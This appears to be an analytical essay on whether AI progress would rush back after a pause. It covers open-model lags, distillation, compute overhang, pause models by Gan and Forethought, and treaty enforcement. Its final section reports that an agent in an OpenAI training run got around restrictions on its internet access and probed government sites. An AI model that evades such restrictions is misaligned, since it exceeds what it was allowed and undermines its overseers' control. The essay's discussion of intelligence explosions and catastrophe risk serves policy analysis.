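The choice of test affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to measure the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model passing it. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. Developers of open models probably tune them more heavily to the public tests. Part of the difference may be spurious, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, and some closed developers have had access to parts of the "private" tests.

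In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

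AISI cautions that its results do not measure other capabilities or predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.

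All these figures are raw leads, measured while the leaders kept advancing. A follower that stays four months behind is advancing as fast as the leader, so its speed ratio is 1. Epoch's average lag for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so on its index the followers have lost a little ground. AISI's tests show them gaining, and if the lag fell from about 8 months to about 5.5 over roughly a year, open models advanced about 1.2 times as fast as closed ones. Both results are far below the ratios of 3 or 4 in East Asia's fastest decades, and look more like the long-run state of Nelson and Phelps' equation, in which a follower settles at a constant distance behind a moving leader.

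Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This assumes that catching up takes no longer than the lead itself. Some advances have also spread much faster than others. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, whereas DeepSeek-R1 matched several of the scores of OpenAI's first reasoning model after about four months.

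A leading laboratory that paused alone might catch up faster than these followers do, because many of them are short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The followers therefore lag partly because they lack compute and partly because know-how spreads slowly. A laboratory that kept its data centres during the pause would lack only the know-how, unless its rivals also stopped publishing or selling access to their best models.

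### What does copying a leader's outputs contribute?

A follower can learn from a closed model by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. Developers loosely call this distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to a leader's general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the techniques its developers used. A model's size also limits how much it can learn through distillation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science. Models trained on its answers scored 62 percent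 with 32 billion parameters and 34 percent with 1.5 billion.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. He still doubts that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is crucial to these companies' abilities. Such answers sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem, so followers need absorptive capacity here too.

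The newest training methods also leave less to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best on the model's own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the large recent gains come from this stage and that copied answers are only a convenient start. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 without any copied reasoning, although the result was less polished. The essay concludes that Chinese progress would continue without access to American models. Its author has a stake in this, since Zyphra uses distillation, but Lambert makes much the same point about reinforcement learning.

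Followers can also copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little published information. Knowing the problem could be solved helped them. After a worldwide pause, developers would have neither that assurance nor a stronger model to learn from.

### Would chips keep accumulating?

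If the compute used to train leading models kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase about a thousandfold over the length of a five-year pause. Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by about 30 percent a year, according to an Epoch figure cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 3.7. The remaining factor of about 280 would have to come from spending more on chips, either during the pause or in a rush of orders after it.

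Spending is currently high. In April 2026, Epoch described the American data-centre programme as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. But its growth is uneven. In posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch predicted that no data centre would be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which growth would return to its trend.

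Whether companies would keep buying chips during a worldwide pause depends on what they could use them for. If they could still sell access to existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose, they would need more chips to serve a growing number of users. They could switch those chips to training when the pause ended. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay at AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and that a single copy runs on about eight. On those figures, a company running 1,250 copies for its customers would already own as many chips as it took to train GPT-4.

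However, Epoch found that AI developers spend most of their compute budget on experiments. A ban on capability work would end most of that demand. Companies also order chips years ahead because they expect better models to attract more customers. Both points support Heninger's doubt that chips would keep improving at their usual pace. Some compute would very probably accumulate, but a thousandfold increase in five years looks unlikely.

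A pause by one developer would hardly affect the chip market, because its competitors would keep buying chips. When the developer resumed, better chips would be on sale, but it would have to outbid those competitors for them. A country that paused might not be able to buy them at all, since American export controls already keep many advanced chips from Chinese companies.

### The falling cost of a known capability

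Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs to match what somebody has already achieved, which is called catch-up algorithmic progress. They also raise what the largest training runs can achieve, which is progress at the frontier. People often confuse the two. Catch-up can be faster because followers can distil from existing models and know that their goal is reachable. Frontier progress is harder to measure because nobody has tested older methods with today's compute, so their results have to be estimated.

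For some time the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year. It came from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In December 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated a much faster fall for 2023 to 2025, taking the later stages of training into account.

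The post starts with a score on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. It then identifies the first model that reached that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute for that score. The table shows six of the twelve scores for which the post estimates a rate.

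| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Compute falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2 |

The median over all twelve scores is a factor of 16 a year, which means the required compute halves about every three months. An average that gives more weight to the scores the author trusted most is 57. The median is the safer summary, because removing one score, the 45 row, lowers the weighted average to about 25. For the following year, the author expected a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

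The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised several objections in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first suspected that the result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because almost any later model would look efficient beside them. When the author removed both, the estimate fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong on this point.

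His other objections hold up better. The method's results range from about 2 to 30,000 depending on the score used, so it cannot be very reliable. Later models are also more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests, which makes them look more capable than they are. And reasoning models do part of their work when they answer a question, so a model that is cheap to train can be expensive to use. The index includes the higher score this work produces, but the estimate leaves out the extra cost of running the model.

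Shah still agreed that 3 was too low. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, scored nearly 66 on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2025. He predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with around 3 × 10²³, or 13 times less, though he thought this would overstate true catch-up progress. Current scores can't be used to check the forecast because Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder. The best closed model scored only 60 on the new version in June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

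The catch-up rate applies directly when one developer pauses. If the rate is 20, a laboratory that returned after a year would need a twentieth of the compute its rivals had used to match what they had achieved by the time it stopped. The rate also matters for a ban that sets a fixed compute limit. At the same rate, a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁵ calculations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit a year later, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training runs.

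Compounding the catch-up rate over a worldwide pause would be a mistake. Five years at a factor of 20 a year comes to 3.2 million, but that would be a saving on models that already existed, and much of it might come from copying them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess of only about tenfold for the total improvement from core learning methods since 2018, or between 30 and 40 percent a year. That excludes the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the author says he is no expert on training language models.

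He attributes much of the rest to better training data, distillation and software tuned to particular chips. His example is a small model called nanochat, which matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. He divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from learning methods and 2.5 from software tuning. The split is a guess, but it shows how costs can fall hugely with only modest progress in the methods that would advance the frontier.

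### What developers learn only from training runs

Methods that researchers devise during a pause may fail at full scale, and some mistakes show up only at that scale. Until 2022, developers divided their compute badly between making models larger and training them on more text. The error did little harm while training runs were small, and finding it required many large runs. If a pause had begun in 2020, developers might have returned with far more compute and still divided it badly.

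Stein-Perlman described two extreme possibilities for a developer that suddenly trains a much larger model than anyone has before. In the first, capability depends on compute alone, so the developer gets the full benefit of the extra chips. In the second, nearly all the extra compute is wasted because nobody knows how to use it at that size. He expected the truth to lie in between. If it is close to the second, developers would have to work up through intermediate sizes. A thousandfold increase in tenfold steps would take three training runs, or nine months at Epoch's round figure of three months per run, not counting any time needed to study the results.

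How much developers could still learn during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. Stein-Perlman noted that if they could train new models but not release them, they would lose little of this knowledge. If they could sell old models but not train new ones, they would learn from users but not about larger training runs. Stein-Perlman also doubted that staff who had worked on scaling up models could easily switch to inventing better methods. New ideas might therefore accumulate no faster than usual, even with many skilled people free to work on them.

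A laboratory's skills could also decay during a pause, because progress helps it keep its researchers, as Stein-Perlman pointed out. If only one company paused, many of its researchers would probably go to rivals, and it could later hire some of them back with newer knowledge, much as Samsung hired Korean engineers from American chip makers. After a worldwide pause of ten years, those who returned would know only the old methods. Papers, software and the old models would survive, so the next generation would not start from nothing. Nobody knows how long rebuilding a team would take, because no leading AI developer has stopped for years.

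### Income, compute and test scores

National income, compute and benchmark scores measure different things, so a speed ratio calculated from one does not apply to the others. Income measures what an economy produces, and an income of $20,000 is twice an income of $10,000. Compute is an input, more like an economy's investment than its output. A benchmark score measures a sample of what a model can do, but a model that scores 60 is not twice as capable as one that scores 30.

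Converting everything into years of ordinary progress helps, but the result depends on how the conversion is done. In early 2026, open models trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, but Epoch estimated the lag at four months, or six on the stricter test.

Large factors of compute also become much smaller numbers when converted into years of progress. Suppose better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together normally give developers the equivalent of ten times more compute each year. Unused chips and methods worth a factor of 1,000 would then equal three years of ordinary progress. A developer that used all of them within a year, while also making that year's normal gains, would make four years of progress in one, a speed ratio of 4.

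## How fast do models say AI would advance after a pause?

Unused chips and methods speed up a restart only if developers can quickly turn them into better AI systems. Nobody has measured how quickly they could do this, so the estimates come from models whose inputs are judgments. In two papers dated November 2026, Gan modelled pauses by one country and by all countries. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast AI would advance if a long agreement between the United States and China broke down.

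Estimates differ widely. Gan's equations imply that development would run at about 1.6 times its ordinary speed after a one-year worldwide pause. Forethought estimates 25 times the ordinary speed after a pause of about three years and 600 times after a pause of ten.

### If only the leader stops

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It expects that if the Americans halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from training on American models' answers and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Both figures are judgments. Researchers have measured similar lags for open models, but only while the leading developers were still advancing.

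Gan wrote down an equation that can reproduce both estimates. Let G be the capability gap. Each month the follower gains an amount a from its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ (delta) of the remaining gap, as in Nelson and Phelps' equation. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ at the moment of the halt, then t months later it is

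G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ

Unlike Nelson and Phelps' follower, this one reaches the leader, because its own research continues.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both sides were advancing at a + δG₀, so the raw lead was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Catching up takes longer than that if the follower learns from the leader, because it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. If u is δG₀/a, the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to progress from its own research at the halt, then catch-up time divided by raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio equals 1 for a follower that learns nothing from the leader and rises with the follower's dependence on the leader's work.

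With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. In that case, about 80 percent of the follower's progress came from diffusion. The table tracks this follower and gives the gap in months of the leader's ordinary progress.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
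| 6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2 |

In this model, when only the leader pauses, the follower closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. The follower never moves faster than it did before the halt, and its average speed ratio over the year is only 0.5.

The 80 percent share is inferred from the two estimates, not measured. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lead 58 percent. Chinese developers would catch up sooner if they depend less on American work than the AI Futures Project thinks. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would need six months to catch up if it kept pace through its own research alone, and 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader.

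Keeping know-how secret would help the leader only moderately. In the full version of the model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, halving the rate at which know-how spreads lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example above, that minimum is a fifth of the leader's ordinary speed. At half speed, the gap would settle at about 2.2 months of ordinary progress. In the full version, the leader can keep its lead by spending as little as 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with the usual 50 percent. This is so low because the scenario's follower, at the same capability and date, does research only 13 percent as fast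 as the leader. That 13 percent also comes from the assumed lead and catch-up time, so a government should not rely on it.

### If everyone stops while compute grows

For a worldwide pause, Gan models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan assumes this period takes 18 months at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, including during a pause, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute and so doubles every twelve months.

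More capable models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the stretch. But they do so with or without a pause, so this effect cancels out when we compare the two cases at the same capability level. What remains is a fixed amount of research that the developer has to get through. If research speed is 1 at the start, it is 2^(t/12) after t months, and the total over 18 months is proportional to

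2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83

Now suppose everyone pauses for the first twelve months. Compute has quadrupled when work resumes, so research starts at twice its old speed. The stretch then takes D months, where

2 × (2^(D/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives a D of about 11.2 months. The stretch ends in month 23.2 instead of month 18, a delay of 5.2 months. Developers cover 18 months of ordinary progress in 11.2 months, so the average speed ratio is 1.6. The ratio and the delay are calculated from the paper's equations. Gan reports the same figure, 11.24 months, but as the time a secret programme would need to cover the stretch if it began a year into a pause.

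Developers regain a little over half of the lost year. The speed ratio is 2 right after the restart and falls to about 1.35 by the end. It falls because a developer that never paused would also have had more chips by the time it reached the later levels.

The same calculation works for other pauses:

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Months to cover the stretch | Delay at its end (months) | Average speed ratio |
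|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2× | 14.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 4× | 11.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 years | 64× | 3.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1.0 | 43.0 | 19 |

The three-year row agrees with another of Gan's results, in which a leader that waits 36 months finishes the stretch in month 39.6. The five-year row takes the equations further than the paper does. A longer pause causes a longer delay but a faster restart, so someone who cares mainly about the date would rank these pauses in the opposite order from someone concerned mainly with speed.

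For a one-year pause, the speed ratio does not depend much on any single assumption. If compute only doubled during the year, because companies bought fewer chips, the ratio would be 1.3. The ratio would be 1.8 if the stretch normally took 9 months, and 1.4 if it took 36 months. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the ratio would be about 2.1.

The length of the stretch is especially uncertain. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts for it have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

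The assumptions matter much more for longer pauses. The ratio of 19 after five years depends on a thousandfold increase in compute, which is unlikely during a ban. The model also assumes that developers resume at full effectiveness on the first day, with no skills to rebuild. But it leaves out any new methods developed during the pause, which would make the restart faster.

### Why Forethought's figures are so much higher

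The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

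Forethought objects to how the plan slows AI down. From about 2030, the two governments hold back progress in software but let the stock of chips keep growing. They want to avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better successors at an accelerating pace. If the agreement collapsed, the extra chips would be available to speed up such an explosion.

Its calculation has total compute growing about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It also uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so a collapse in 2033 would make the explosion 5², or 25, times faster. By 2040 there would have been four tenfold increases, making it 5⁴, or 625, times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks after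 a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

Gan assumes a weaker response, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute makes research only 3.2 times faster. The table applies both assumptions to the same amounts of compute.

| Extra compute | Speed-up if research rises with the square root | Speed-up at fivefold per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
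| 4× (one-year pause in Gan's scenario) | 2 | 2.6 |
| 100× (Plan A by 2033) | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000× (Plan A by 2040) | 100 | 625 |

Most of the difference in speed-up comes from the amount of compute, which depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. If the speed-up is the square root of the increase in compute, going from 4 to 100 times the compute raises it from 2 to 10. Assuming a stronger response to compute raises the speed-up at 100 times the compute from 10 to 25.

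Both sources assume similar growth in compute at first, fourfold a year in Gan's scenario and fivefold in Plan A. From 2034, growth in Plan A falls to about 1.6-fold a year. Ten years at Gan's constant rate would multiply compute by about a million, a hundred times more than in Plan A. A ten-year pause on Gan's assumptions would therefore also end with an enormous speed-up.

The comparisons also differ in their baseline. Gan's ratio of 1.6 is an average relative to a developer that never paused and so kept getting more chips. Forethought compares the later explosion with one that starts with the compute of 2030, so its figures are closer to the starting speeds in Gan's model than to the averages. After three years, the starting speed in Gan's model is 8 times the old speed, while the average ratio is about 5.

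The figure for 2040 is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project gives a range for compute growth between 2034 and 2040, and Forethought uses the middle of it. Using the ends of the range instead would give a speed-up of about 240 or 1,600. The fivefold response is also a judgment about conditions nobody has observed, and the calculation applies it four times in a row.

Some research may also take time however many chips a developer has. Suppose 10 percent of a year's work cannot be sped up, for example because people have to inspect the results of one experiment before designing the next. If everything else goes 25 times faster, the year's work takes about seven weeks, a total speed-up of 7.4. If everything else goes 600 times faster, the total speed-up is still below 10. Even if only 1 percent of the work cannot be sped up, the total is about 86. An overall speed-up of 600 is much harder to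 believe than one of 25, because compute would have to relieve practically all bottlenecks rather than most of them.

The danger may also be greater than compute alone suggests. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt the forbidden ones almost at once. More companies and countries would also own enough chips for an explosion of their own. Forethought fears that each would be tempted to break the agreement first, because whoever waited might face a rival with superintelligence within a week.

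How much this should count against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the extra chips could create a new danger. Forethought is sympathetic to the plan overall, despite these objections.

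### Can governments prevent the rush?

The AI Futures Project accepts that AI could advance very fast once an international agreement dissolves, because compute withheld from capability work could then be used for it. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working.

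Each country would keep a reserve of chips matching its holdings before the agreement. If the destruction worked, compute would therefore fall back to roughly its old level, and most of the speed-up would disappear. Any algorithms published in the meantime would remain.

Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a violator's data centres would work. An intelligence explosion that takes days leaves almost no time to detect a violation. The violator could also defend its data centres, or copy its models elsewhere before losing them. Above all, the other government might decide not to destroy its rival's data centres, because it would lose its own as well. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would here discourage a government from responding to a violation. To stop the violator from rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry,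 which by then could be most of the economy.

The obvious alternative is to limit chips instead of software. Less compute would accumulate, and a collapse would be less sudden. But algorithms spread more easily than data centres, and Forethought thinks gaining capability through compute is probably safer, partly because developers can run large models whose reasoning people can read. It still leans towards limiting chips first, because a government can add data centres later much more easily than it can destroy valuable ones.

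*Additional research for Plan A*, from the plan's designers, attributes the criticism to Tom Davidson and proposes working out a version that relies mainly on limiting compute, which would also be easier to enforce. Commenting on the announcement of AI Futures Project's plan, one reader guessed that tight limits on the compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

Accumulating compute also makes cheating faster. Gan calculates how long a follower would need to reach a paused leader if it secretly resumed at different points in a worldwide pause:

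| Secret restart after | Months to reach the paused leader |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 |
| 6 months | 10.3 |
| 12 months | 8.6 |
| 18 months | 7.1 |
| 24 months | 5.7 |

The capability gap is the same in every row, but the follower has more chips in each successive row. The leader must therefore notice and respond faster as the pause goes on, which requires more monitoring. With illustrative values for each country's gains and the cost of monitoring, both countries would find enough monitoring worth the cost only until about month 19 of a planned 36. Halving the cost extends this to about month 32, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last.

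If the pause ends as planned, governments can limit the speed of the restart. Gan shows that a developer that starts a year late can follow its old path without accelerating if it puts 12.5 percent of its compute into capability research instead of 50 percent. The share would be about 0.8 percent after a three-year delay and about 0.05 percent after five years. So a large overhang need not lead to a rush, but the longer the pause, the stricter the limit and the more a developer gains by breaking it. The limit also needs a government willing to enforce it, which would be missing if the pause ended because an agreement collapsed.

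### When is a faster restart more dangerous?

In a 2026 working paper that Gan cites, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Whether faster progress after a pause is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), whose approach Gan follows, separate two kinds of risk. The first builds up with every month that a dangerous model is in use, so moving through the same levels of capability faster reduces it. The second comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If that risk depends only on how far capability rises, speed doesn't affect it.

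On these assumptions, a pause can reduce the danger even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds only a little risk while it lasts, because the existing model is not very dangerous. It removes about seven times as much risk afterwards, because developers spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because everyone spends a year with a model that is already dangerous.

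The result changes if haste is dangerous. For example, the monthly risk from new advances might rise with the square of their speed. A developer that moves twice as fast would then make the same advances in half as many months, but each month would be four times as risky, so the total risk would double. At 25 times the speed, it would be 25 times as large. Gan notes that a pause could then add danger, and identifies this as the worry behind the overhang argument.

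Haste probably adds danger at very high speeds. If it did not, and nobody was learning about safety, a one-day intelligence explosion would be safer than a year-long one, because people would be exposed to each model for less time. That is hard to accept, since a developer needs time to discover that one model is unsafe before using it to build the next. At a speed ratio of 1.6, it is more reasonable to assume that speed does not matter, although nobody has tested this.

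Safety research matters much more than speed in Gan's calculations. At full speed without a pause, the scenario has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. (Gan also cites far lower estimates: a forecasting group's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.) A twelve-month pause that moves the compute from capability to safety research reduces the probability to 20 percent, even if developers then resume at full effort and partly catch up. If they instead repeat their old path at its old pace, the probability is 15 percent. The two pauses start six weeks apart, so the slower restart may explain only part of the difference.

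These benefits assume that what researchers learn from today's models also protects people from later ones. Gan tests a version in which half that knowledge is lost by the end of the stretch and the strongest models make safety research three times as productive. The best time to pause then moves from the start to month 9.2. With the slower restart, pausing at the start still reduces the probability of catastrophe by 45 percentage points, compared with 48 at the best time.

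So on these numbers, even someone who expects most safety progress to come from studying advanced models might favour an early pause. They would have less reason to favour one if early knowledge carried over less well than assumed here, or if AI advanced so much faster after the pause that there was no time to study the later models.

### The laboratories' pauses of 2026

Developers have paused and resumed some of their work, but none of these pauses resembles the pauses in the models. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began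 releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 17 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the recent trend of 14 or 15, so the score shows neither a lasting setback nor a burst of catch-up. But the pause was far too short to expect either. At the usual pace, scores rise about 0.6 points in two weeks, and Epoch's estimate for a single older model has shifted by 0.4 points between editions of its table.

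*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. On Artificial Analysis' index, Fable 5.1 scored 53 in early September and Opus 5.5 scored 58 by the end of the month. We can't infer a rebound from these releases, or how fast research was moving before or after the pause, because companies develop models for months and release them at irregular intervals. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before its next pretraining run will be just as hard to interpret unless we know when the model would otherwise have been ready.

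Too little compute accumulates in a few weeks to test the overhang argument. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5 percent in two weeks and 17 percent in six. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would resume about 3 percent faster after two weeks and 8 percent faster after six. Nobody could detect a difference that small from a few model releases. The companies also continued much of their other work, and their rivals did not stop, so a company that resumed could learn from what others had done.

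OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards. The pause would be a better test of how fast AI advances afterward if it lasted many months and OpenAI published its rate of progress before and after. Even then, it would show how one company catches up while others advance, not what happens after everyone has stopped.
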